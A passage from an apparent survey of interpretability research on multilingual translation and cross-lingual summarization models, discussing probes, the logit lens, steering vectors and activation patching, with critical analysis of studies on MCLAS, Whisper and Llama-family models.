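Billa used a related method, LEACE, on speech models that answer questions without writing a transcript. Removing 159 directions that predict the spoken text reduced Ultravox's accuracy at sorting news into four topics from 82.9% to 0%, and at deciding whether a review was positive or negative from 86.1% to 0%. Removing 159 random directions left accuracy at 78.9% and 84.6%. Billa concludes that the models need an internal text representation.

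However, a model that had only lost the transcript could still guess correctly about half the time on a question with two answers. A score of 0% suggests that Ultravox could no longer produce a valid answer. Billa also removed the directions during answer generation, so the procedure may have damaged the model's ability to write as well as its record of the audio. Removing them only at the audio positions would better isolate the effect of losing the transcript.

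### Comparing languages in a translation model

Another approach compares whole sets of states without choosing a property in advance. Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019) did this in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, using a 375-million-parameter translation model for 103 languages. Every language pair shares all the parameters, and a marker at the start of the source sentence specifies the target language. They gave the model nearly 3,000 sentences, each with equivalent versions in every language, and averaged the states over each sentence.

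They use SVCCA to compare two languages' hidden states at a given layer. SVCCA first keeps the directions that account for 99% of the variation in each set of states. It then finds linear transformations that make the two sets correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the correlations. A score of 1 means a linear transformation can convert one language's states into the other's.

When the model translated into English, the encoder's states for different source languages became more similar toward the top layers, but remained far from perfectly aligned. Related languages formed clusters. Serbian and Croatian, which use different alphabets in these data, were closest to each other from the start and nearly coincided at the top. In the decoder, however, the English states diverged depending on the source language. When the model translated from English, the encoder's states for the same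 English sentences diverged depending on the target language. Kudugunta and colleagues conclude that the change from source to target is gradual and that the boundary between encoder and decoder is blurry.

In MCLAS, both summaries use the same encoder output, so any difference in how it handles the document must arise in the decoder.

Languages can still be distinguishable when their hidden states are highly similar. If every French state were the English state plus the same fixed vector, SVCCA would give a score of 1, but a linear probe could identify the language every time. A high score is compatible with a shared store of meaning plus a language label, and also with the heavily shared heads that Kim and colleagues found, but it doesn't show what the shared part contains.

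*On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019), an early probing study, found that models for four languages encoded word forms, grammar and meaning about as well as models for one language pair, or better. Sharing a model across languages improved the encoder's states at the same model size, but the decoder's states improved only in larger models.

### Probes for language and task

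Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, trained linear probes on Whisper, an encoder-decoder model that transcribes and translates speech. Whisper sometimes writes fluent text for recordings that contain only noise or music. A probe on the decoder's state at the last token distinguished such recordings from real speech with 100% accuracy in layers 10 to 28. The decoder wrote the text anyway, so this looks like another case of information that is present but unused. However, the state at the last token also reflects the transcript, so the probe may instead be recognizing wording that is characteristic of text invented from noise, if such text tends to have it.

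Language probes have the same problem. *Adapting Where It Matters* (2026) averages the states of a Whisper decoder layer over a whole utterance and trains a linear probe to name the language. A decoder that writes a Korean sentence processes Korean words, so the probe could succeed by recognizing them. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) applies language probes to all 268 layers of six language models, using the last token of sentences in five languages. That token often reveals the language too.

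*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) trained probes on versions of GPT-2 to identify whether a prompt's task was sentiment, arithmetic or question answering. Accuracy climbed sharply after the middle layer in the medium-sized model but peaked in the middle of the smallest. However, arithmetic prompts contain numbers and sentiment prompts contain opinions, so a probe can tell them apart without detecting how the model solves them.

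None of these studies trained a probe to tell translating from summarizing. In MCLAS, a probe that separates the first summary from the second would succeed trivially, because the two are in different languages. Transum would be a better place to start because it uses a task marker. An experimenter could keep the Chinese text and the English output so far the same, change only the marker, and train a probe on the decoder's states, so that language could not distinguish the two labels. The probe might detect only the marker, so the experimenter would also have to remove the information it found from those states and check whether Transum's outputs for the two tasks became alike.

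### The logit lens

A probe needs labels and training. The logit lens needs neither, because it uses the part of the model that chooses the next word. Normally the model multiplies its last state by an output matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token. The lens does the same with the state $h_l$ after an earlier layer $l$:

$$p_l = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\, \text{norm}(h_l)\bigr)$$

The result is a guess at the next token from each layer. If a model translating the French word *chat* into Hindi gave "cat" in the middle layers and the Hindi word only in the last layers, we might suspect that it translates by way of English.

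In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in single-word translation. They tested 400 words in 108 language pairs on the 8-billion-parameter versions of Aya-23 and Llama-3.1. When the final translation was correct, an earlier layer had already given a correct translation in a language other than the target in 92.6% of cases for Aya-23 and 91.6% for Llama-3.1. Only 30.7% and 48.5% of these early translations, respectively, were in English. The models switched to the target language in roughly the last four layers.

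They interpret this as an internal pipeline that first finds the concept and then translates it. The criterion is lenient, since a correct word in any other language at any earlier layer is enough. Still, the result shows that the lens can find an intermediate answer when one exists.

The lens works poorly when a layer stores information in a form that the output matrix can't decode. In Billa's results for Qwen2-Audio, a trained probe at layer 16 recovered about 51% of the characters in the spoken text, but only 1.3% of the tokens from the lens occurred in the transcript. By layer 31, the probe had fallen to 29% and the lens had risen to 22%. Characters and tokens aren't directly comparable, but the opposite trends suggest that the hidden states contained the text long before the lens could recover it. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of grammar, likewise describes middle layers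 where a probe can recover information that the model can't yet use for output.

The tuned lens is meant to correct for this by adding a trained linear step at each layer that predicts the final state from the earlier one. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared both lenses with a third method, which groups states by language and checks which group a new state most resembles. For the same states, the ordinary lens gave English more weight, while the other two methods favored the languages in the task. Bayazit and colleagues warn that the tuned lens may partly replace what a layer contains with the final answer. The presence or absence of English words in the middle layers therefore doesn't prove whether a model works in English.

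Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*. They found the vocabulary tokens nearest to the vectors that three speech models pass to their language models. When the speech encoder was Whisper, the nearest tokens tended to express the meaning in English, even when the speech was in another language. In Phi-4-Multimodal, the nearest tokens were English words that sounded like the input. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on whether the encoder's training included translation. If so, training on several tasks can change what a state represents, but three models are too few to establish this.

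### Summaries in 24 languages

Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, used the logit lens to study cross-lingual summarization. They asked language models to summarize 200 English news articles directly in 24 other languages. Unlike MCLAS, these models don't write a summary in the document's language first. If they summarize and then translate, they must do so internally, and the logit lens might show words of an English summary in the middle layers.

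Ryu and colleagues calculated two scores for 12 languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. For the translation score, they take the most likely token at layer $l$ and output position $t$. It gets a score $s_{l,t}$ of 1 if it is in the target language's script. Otherwise it gets the confidence of a language-identification program that it belongs to the target language. The layer's score is the average over all $N$ output tokens:

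$$S^{\text{tran}}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} s_{l,t}$$

For the summarization score, they collect all the tokens of a reference summary in a set $R$. If $p_{l,t}(w)$ is the probability that the lens gives to token $w$, they find the highest value for any token in $R$ at each position, then average these values over the output:

$$m_{l,t} = \max_{w \in R}\, p_{l,t}(w), \qquad S^{\text{summ}}(l) = \frac{m_{l,1} + m_{l,2} + \dots + m_{l,N}}{N}$$

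They calculate this once with the English reference summary and once with the one in the target language.

| Model | Translation score starts to rise | Translation and target-language summary scores jump |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Layer 20 | Layer 23 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 29 |
| Tiny-Aya-Global | Layer 28 | Layer 35 |

The English summary score was largely absent at every layer. Ryu and colleagues conclude that translation and summarization emerge together rather than in separate stages. This resembles the 2021 claim that MCLAS does both at once, but the evidence is stronger than the count of attention heads used to support that claim.

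### Do the two behaviors really emerge together?

The scoring method causes part of the coincidence. Apart from tokens that languages share, such as digits, the target-language reference contains only target-language tokens. If the lens gives all target-language tokens a combined probability of 5% at some layer, the summary score there can't exceed 0.05, even if the model has already determined every fact in the summary. The score can therefore rise only when the model switches to the target language.

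The summarization score could still rise later than the translation score, but this is unlikely because $R$ includes common words and punctuation, and any of them counts at any position. Almost any fluent text in the target language would therefore raise the score. A simple control would be to recalculate the score with the reference summary of a different article, much as Hewitt and Liang compare real labels with random ones. Only the difference between the two scores would reflect summarization of this article.

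In Chinese, the two behaviors might emerge at different layers. Chinese tokens appeared markedly earlier than those of other target languages in both Qwen models, so the limit on the summary score would lift earlier too. Ryu and colleagues don't mention an earlier rise in the summary score for Chinese. If that score also jumped only at layers 23 and 29, the models were producing Chinese well before they were producing the summary.

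The missing English summary is stronger evidence, because nothing in the definition prevents the English score from rising. If the models wrote a complete English summary internally, word by word, we would expect to see some of it. But the summary score depends on a token's probability, while the translation score depends only on which token ranks first. Suppose "crash" is the right word, and at a middle layer the lens gives it a probability of 0.03 and every other token less. The top token is English, but the English summary score is only 0.03. Middle layers often look like this through the lens, with an English token ranked first but no token given a high probability. Ryu and colleagues' formula also omits the normalization step that Bafna and colleagues include. If they did leave it out in practice, shorter state vectors in the middle layers would make the probabilities even flatter.

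This could partly explain why Bafna and colleagues found intermediate answers and Ryu and colleagues didn't, since Bafna's group looked at the top token and ignored its probability. The models and tasks also differed. To make the two studies easier to compare, one could count how often the top token in the middle layers belongs to the article's English summary and how often it belongs to another article's summary.

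The model may also do much of the summarizing while it processes the article, before it writes any output. Ryu and colleagues examined only the positions of the output tokens, so they would miss any marking of important facts at the article's own positions. The model also doesn't have to produce an English word at any layer to choose what to include. The results are therefore evidence against an internal English draft that the lens can read, but they leave open whether the model selects the content first and then puts it into the target language.

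Ryu and colleagues also found that names and numbers the model had invented became likely at about the same layers where the two scores jumped, while the probability of those it had wrongly left out stayed near zero. This, too, follows largely from the definitions, because the model wrote the invented names, which must therefore be likely by the last layer, and never wrote the omitted ones. The late jump shows when the error becomes readable, but the cause may lie earlier.

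### Steering with an English summary

Ryu and colleagues then tried to improve Qwen3.5-2B by changing its states. For each article, they had the model write an English summary and recorded its states. They removed the direction that separates English from the target language, using the same kind of projection as Elazar and colleagues, and averaged the result into a single vector $a$. While the model wrote the target-language summary, they moved each state entering layer 23 a tenth of the way toward that vector:

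$$\tilde{h} = h + 0.1\,(a - h)$$

A language model rated the summaries. The table shows the scores with and without steering. It also shows the relevance score when the model wrote an English summary and then translated it.

| Language | Consistency with the article | Fluency | Relevance | Relevance, summarize then translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.23 → 3.35 | 4.01 → 4.16 | 3.55 → 3.67 | 3.77 |
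| Korean | 3.05 → 3.25 | 3.12 → 3.96 | 3.22 → 3.41 | 3.56 |
| Greek | 2.67 → 2.69 | 3.39 → 3.63 | 3.00 → 3.03 | 3.43 |
| Bengali | 2.63 → 2.61 | 1.85 → 2.48 | 2.68 → 2.53 | 3.27 |
| Georgian | 1.34 → 1.19 | 1.26 → 1.16 | 1.18 → 1.12 | 1.74 |

Steering improved the summaries in Arabic and Korean, and slightly in Greek. It made Bengali summaries more fluent but less relevant, and Georgian ones worse in every respect. The ordinary pipeline still produced more relevant summaries than steering in all five languages.

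The gains don't show that translation and summarization happen together. If anything, they suggest that the two happen separately, because states from an English summary can help only if the later layers can turn some of their content into Korean. But the largest gain was in fluency, and a single average vector can't specify the order of the facts or much detail. Steering with the vector from another article's English summary would test whether the content matters. If that helped just as much, the vector would be improving summaries in general, not supplying content from the article.

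*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) steers the output language instead. It calculates a vector for each language from translation data and uses the same vectors in cross-lingual summarization. The vectors worked in both tasks, which suggests that the choice of language is partly separate from the task. The method picks layers where languages share a good deal but remain distinct. It measures sharing as the fraction $f$ of the variation among the language vectors that lies along one common direction, and distinctness as $1 - f$.

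The logit lens would be harder to apply to MCLAS. If a Chinese word appeared in the middle layers while the Chinese-to-English model was writing the English summary, it would suggest translation, but it could have come from either the document or the first summary, since both are in Chinese. An experimenter would need cases where the two use different words for the same thing, such as a document that has "officers" and a first summary that has "police". If the first summary's word appeared before the English one, that would favor the cascade hypothesis for that word. With only six decoder layers, though, there may be little room for an intermediate word to appear.

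## Activation patching in models that translate

A probe can show that a decoder's state contains a death toll, but not that the decoder uses it. Activation patching tests whether it does by copying part of a network's internal state from one run into another and measuring how the output changes. In translation, researchers have used it to find out which attention heads matter, and whether the same heads and states also serve other tasks.

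### One patch, step by step

Take the prompt `English: "cloud" - 中文: "`, where 中文 means "Chinese". A model that can translate continues with the Chinese word for cloud. To test whether a particular attention head helps, we would

1. give the model this prompt and record every component's output, along with the score of the correct Chinese word, say 20;
2. give it `English: "cloud" - Nothing: "`, which has the same form but doesn't ask for a translation, and record every component's output again;
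3. run the first prompt once more, but replace the head's output at the last token with its output from the second prompt;
4. compare the scores.

If the correct word's score drops from $y = 20$ to $\tilde{y} = 19.4$, the effect of the patch is

$$\delta = \frac{\tilde{y} - y}{y} = \frac{19.4 - 20}{20} = -3\%$$

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, used this measure and prompts like these.

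In the simplest form of activation patching, every later component reacts to the copied state. Path patching holds some components fixed so that the change can travel only by a chosen route. Zhang and colleagues kept all the other attention heads at their values from the first prompt, so only the residual stream and the feed-forward networks could carry the change to the output. This stops other heads from compensating, but it misses heads that act through later heads. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes how to find such heads. Researchers start at the output, find the connections into it that matter, and then repeat this for the component at the other end of each one.

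### Interpreting the result

A large effect shows that the head's output differs between the two prompts and that the difference matters for the answer. Patching does not detect anything the head contributes equally in both prompts. Both prompts above contain "cloud", so patching a head that reads the word the same way in both would have no effect, even if the translation depended on that head. To find that head, we would have to change "cloud" to "flower" in the second prompt and leave the rest unchanged.

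The absence of an effect is harder to interpret. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that its meaning depends on which run receives the patch. Noising copies a state from the changed run into the clean one, as in the example, and tests whether the model can do without the original state. Denoising copies a state from the clean run into the changed one and tests whether that state is enough to restore the answer.

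| | Noising A or B alone | Denoising A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| The component needs both heads | Output changes | No effect |
| Either head is enough | No effect | Output changes |

If a decoder writes "nine" only when the document and the first summary both give 9, denoising a head that carries only the document's number would seem to have no effect, because the decoder also needs the summary's number. Backup heads create the opposite problem, because when one is noised, the other still performs the same function. A head that shows no effect in one test may therefore show a large effect in the other.

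Even a large effect can mislead if researchers patch only part of a state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* warns that such a patch may work by activating a "dormant parallel pathway". Suppose a state has two numbers. The first is 1 for the clean prompt and −1 for the changed one, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for both prompts, but later layers would respond if it changed. If we copy only the part along the diagonal (1, 1) from the clean run into the changed run, the changed run's state goes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output shifts because the second number is now 1, although the model never uses that number to tell the prompts apart. Copying the whole state would have no effect, which would expose the error.

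### The heads that matter for translating a word

Zhang and colleagues patched every head in Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They used 115 to 139 common words in each of four languages (Chinese, German, Russian and French), and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. They called a head crucial if patching it changed the correct word's score by more than 1%.

Fewer than 5% of the heads were crucial, and most of these were in layers 12 to 20 or the last two layers. Language pairs with the same source or target language shared more than 60% of their crucial heads, and the two directions of one pair shared more than 70%. Feed-forward networks often had much larger effects than heads. Patching a later network typically changed the score by over 5%, and patching the last one changed it by 70%. Bai and colleagues looked only at attention heads in MCLAS, so they could have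 missed much of how it translates.

Only after finding the crucial heads did Zhang and colleagues examine where they attend. Following Kobayashi and colleagues, they combined the attention weights with the value vectors. They sorted the heads into three types:

- source heads, which attend to the word to be translated;
- indicator heads, which attend to language names and to punctuation that signals a translation;
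- positional heads, which attend mainly to neighboring tokens.

This is a sounder use of attention maps than the 2021 head counts. Once patching has shown that a head matters, a map can suggest where the head gets its information. Because "cloud" appears in both prompts, the source heads must respond to it differently when the requested language is Chinese.

To check the selection, Zhang and colleagues replaced each crucial head's output with its average over the changed prompts. Accuracy on English-to-Chinese words fell sharply, but it changed by no more than about 2% when they did the same to random heads. They used the same words for this check as for finding the heads, so it doesn't show how well the selection carries over to new words.

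They also fine-tuned only the crucial heads on translated sentences. The table compares this with training every parameter and with training the same number of parameters in randomly chosen components. The first three columns give BLEU scores, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| What they trained | Chinese to English | German to English | Russian to English | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.6 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 45.9 |
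| All parameters | 20.4 | 35.4 | 25.8 | 42.6 |
| Crucial heads | 21.3 | 37.1 | 27.8 | 46.0 |
| Random components | 16.9 | 32.5 | 23.7 | 45.9 |

Training just 64 crucial heads matched full training. These heads hold at most 4% of the model's 6.7 billion parameters (0.134 or 0.27 billion, depending on which of the paper's tables is right). But training random components achieved 63% of the crucial heads' gain for German and 23% for Chinese. For English to Chinese, the paper reports two different scores for the crucial heads, 30.7 and 27.6, while random components reached 26.4. Training the crucial heads is evidently a good way to improve translation, but training can also improve components that previously did little of the translating.

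Zhang and colleagues found that the set of crucial heads changed markedly after they trained the model on another billion tokens of ordinary text, but hardly changed after they fine-tuned it on translations. The heads found in one model may therefore differ from those in a closely related model. The NeurIPS version of the study, *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), patches subspaces, so the warning about dormant pathways is relevant. According to its abstract, the fine-tuning results suggest that the components found with single words also matter for sentences.

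### Separate heads for language and meaning

The best evidence for specialized heads comes from *Translation Heads*, which tests whole sentences in 20 directions, all from or into English. Each prompt contains five example translations and a new sentence, with no instruction. The study changes this prompt in two ways. One version keeps the meaning of the examples but puts their translations into a mixture of other languages. The other keeps the correct language but replaces the translations with unrelated sentences. Heads that restore the correct answer after the language change are language heads. Those that restore it after the meaning change are called "translation heads" in the paper and "meaning heads" here, to avoid confusion.

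A sentence has many tokens, and the two prompts may lead to the same prediction for most of them. To choose where to patch, the researchers give the model the reference translation $y$ one token at a time. At each position, they compare the predictions after the clean prompt $c$ and the changed prompt $\tilde{c}$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and grows as they move apart. They patch at the position where it is largest:

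$$i^* = \arg\max_i\; D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(\cdot \mid c, y_{<i}) \,\big\|\, P(\cdot \mid \tilde{c}, y_{<i})\bigr)$$

The same rule would help with MCLAS, because the document and the first summary agree on most words of the second summary.

The denoising patch inserts a head's average output over clean prompts into the changed run. Only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were much the same in all 20 translation directions. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of language heads and the top 5% of meaning heads had a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.13. The sets are therefore mostly separate, but they overlap more than chance would predict. If each set had 100 heads, they would share about 23, compared with about 5 for two random sets.

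The researchers then gave the model a sentence with no examples or instruction and added the average outputs of about 1% of the heads of each type. The model translated the sentence about as well as it did when instructed to. When they set the language heads to zero, the model could not write in the right language. Meaning vectors from one translation direction worked nearly as well in others.

*Token Alignment Heads* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports heads that map source-language tokens to target-language tokens. *Translation Heads* notes that removing them confirmed their importance. These heads are the closest counterpart to the 23 self-attention translation heads in MCLAS.

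So language models have heads with distinct functions in translation. But neither study compares translation with summarization. In *Translation Heads*, the test for meaning contrasts correct translations with unrelated sentences. A head that carries content from the source to the output for any purpose, including summarizing, could pass this test.

### One concept in two tasks

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, patched whole residual stream states instead of single heads. They illustrated the method with two Llama-2-7B prompts, one for translating "book" from German to Italian and the other for translating "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

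| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle range, the copied state already specifies Italian but not the word, so the model still gets "lemon" from the prompt it is processing. The model apparently determines the output language before the concept. This order may depend on the task, since a study of factual recall that Dumas and colleagues cite found the reverse. Patching can detect such a sequence before any of it is readable as words, but in Ryu and colleagues' study of cross-lingual summaries, the logit lens showed both behaviors only once the target language appeared.

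Dumas and colleagues then asked whether the model stores a concept separately from its language. If the state for a word is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell}$, averaging over $k$ languages keeps the concept intact:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(z_C + z_{\ell_i}) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

They averaged the states for "book" from prompts in five source languages and inserted the result where the other prompt had "lemon". The model wrote "book" in Chinese, with a higher probability than when they used the state from a single language. If concept and language were inseparable, the average would have mixed five language-specific concepts. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages brought no such improvement, so the benefit came from mixing languages. Six other models showed the same improvement.

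The last experiment inserted the averaged states into a prompt that asked for a dictionary definition. Judging by similarity to reference definitions, the model defined the concept about as well as when given the word itself, or slightly better. States from translation prompts worked about as well as states from definition prompts. This is direct evidence that two tasks can use the same internal state. However, the words were simple, picturable nouns, and both tasks begin with understanding a word. Summarizing also requires choosing what to leave out, which the experiment did not test.

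### The interlingua hypothesis

*The Interlingua Hypothesis* proposes that language models translate by converting a sentence into features that aren't specific to any language or task, then generating the translation from those features. The study derives three predictions and tests the first two on Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B.

If the hypothesis is right, translation quality should depend on how good a model is at each language separately. The researchers predicted the BLEU score $t_{ST}$ for source language $S$ and target language $T$ from the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions in each language, $l_S$ and $l_T$:

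$$t_{ST} = \beta_0 + \beta_S l_S + \beta_T l_T + \beta_{ST}\, l_S l_T$$

The formula explained 73.9% of the variance for Llama and 51.0% for Aya without its last term, which represents an interaction between the languages. Adding that term raised Llama's figure only to 74.1% and left Aya's at 51.0%. This is good evidence against a separate mechanism for each language pair, but a single mechanism used only for translation and shared by every pair would produce the same result.

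The second prediction is that translation and single-language tasks should depend on some of the same components. The study ranks heads by attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient, much as Michel and colleagues did for removing heads. Let $M$ measure how much the model prefers the reference translation after reading the matching source sentence instead of another one. If a head's output is $z_{\text{orig}}$ for the matching sentence and $z_{\text{cf}}$ for the other, its estimated effect is

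$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \nabla_z M \cdot (z_{\text{orig}} - z_{\text{cf}})$$

With a gradient of (0.5, −1) and a difference of (2, 0.4), the estimate is 0.6. Computing the estimate for every head takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

The most influential head in Llama had an average effect of 1.08 in translation, compared with 0.20 when neither source sentence matched the output and 0.14 when the model had to copy a sentence in the same language. This head seems fairly specialized for translation, since copying also requires content from the source. Alternatively, copying may be so easy that changing one head makes little difference.

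Removing the ten heads that most favored correct translations harmed the multiple-choice answers more than removing random heads from the same layers did. The grammar judgments provide much weaker evidence for shared heads. Removing the translation heads lowered Llama's average preference for grammatical sentences by 0.092, against 0.069 for random heads. For Aya, removing random heads lowered this preference more than removing the translation heads did (0.045 against 0.026).

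The third prediction is that a model should translate better after further training on text in a single language. The researchers tested this with Xhosa, using Llama and a smaller model, TinyAya-3B.

| Training | Llama, Xhosa to English | TinyAya, Xhosa to English | Llama, English to Xhosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.84 | 23.46 | 1.39 |
| Mostly Xhosa text, no translations | 24.81 | 26.64 | 2.49 |
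| Xhosa–English translations | 24.88 | 27.80 | 4.25 |

For translation into English, training on text without translations gave 99% of the gain for Llama and 73% for TinyAya. For Llama's translation from English into Xhosa, it gave only 38%. The comparison is slightly uneven because only the training without translations included extra text in English, French and German. According to the paper, models probably also have translation-specific mechanisms. The experiments didn't include summarization.

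### Several tasks in one prediction

*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that a language model can perform several tasks at once. One of its prompts mixed, in random order, 20 additions with the answer in digits and 20 each with the answer in English, French and Spanish, then ended with "91 + 83 →". Llama-3-70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11, which left about 2% for everything else.

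They describe the prediction as a weighted average over tasks:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\, P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

A model can divide its probability between the answers to different tasks without having been trained on prompts that mix them. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on prompts that each contained a single task, such as retrieving the second or the sixth character of a string. When they gave it prompts with equal numbers of examples of those two tasks, it divided its probability about equally between the two answers.

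They also produced the effect by patching. They extracted two states from Llama-3-8B, one that makes the model write a number in German and one that makes it write the number in Italian. When they inserted a weighted average of these states, the German and Italian answers were usually the two most likely, although all other outputs together had a large share of the probability.

These results concern one prediction at a time. After writing its first token, the model tends to settle on a single task, which Xiong and colleagues call "generation collapse". The tasks are also alternatives, each with its own correct answer, and the model doesn't use the result of one to perform another.

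MCLAS could similarly give some weight to translating the first summary and some to summarizing the document. In the example with invented death tolls, suppose translation has weight 0.7 and summarization 0.3. Each task gives "nine" a probability of 0.90 if its own source has 9, and 0.05 if it has 7.

| | First summary: 7 | First summary: 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Document: 7 | 0.05 | 0.645 |
| Document: 9 | 0.305 | 0.90 |

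Both sources matter, so the joint hypothesis is true. The interaction is 0.90 − 0.305 − 0.645 + 0.05 = 0, as it must be if the weights stay fixed. In the earlier example, where each source added to the score for "nine" before the softmax, the interaction was 0.14 in probability and zero in log odds. Testing all four combinations could therefore help distinguish a decoder that splits its probability between two tasks from one that combines evidence from two sources.

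### Are there two kinds of head?

Bai and colleagues sorted cross-attention heads by task, but the patching studies suggest sorting them by function. Some heads identify which language to write, others carry content from the source, and others track position. If a head in MCLAS carries content for both tasks, it can't be correctly classified as either a translation head or a summarization head.

Some heads may still be task-specific, though. The top head in the interlingua study mattered far more for translation than for copying. Xiong and colleagues prove that a seven-layer Transformer can perform several tasks in superposition by giving each task its own heads, although the proof doesn't show that training would lead to this arrangement. MCLAS is a small model trained for one purpose, so it may divide work among its heads differently from a general language model.

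Patching could measure each head's role in MCLAS without assuming that there are two kinds of head. In the base run, the document and first summary both give 7 deaths, and decoding stops at "The crash killed". Experimenters would replace one head's output at a time, first with its output from a run where only the document gives 9, and then with its output from a run where only the first summary does. They would measure how much each replacement raises the probability of "nine". A self-attention head could respond to both changes because of the state path. Experimenters would also need to run denoising tests in the opposite direction and repeat everything with names and other facts.

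All the patching results above come from decoder-only models. Glazer and colleagues applied activation patching to Whisper, an encoder-decoder model, but to study speech recognition. Researchers have removed heads, traced relevance and trained probes in encoder-decoder translators or summarizers, but nobody seems to have patched individual cross-attention heads in a cross-lingual summarizer. According to *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, earlier work on shared representations in encoder-decoder translators mostly used models designed to share them, and judged the sharing by the models' output. In some of those models, sharing all components worked less well than keeping some separate for each language.
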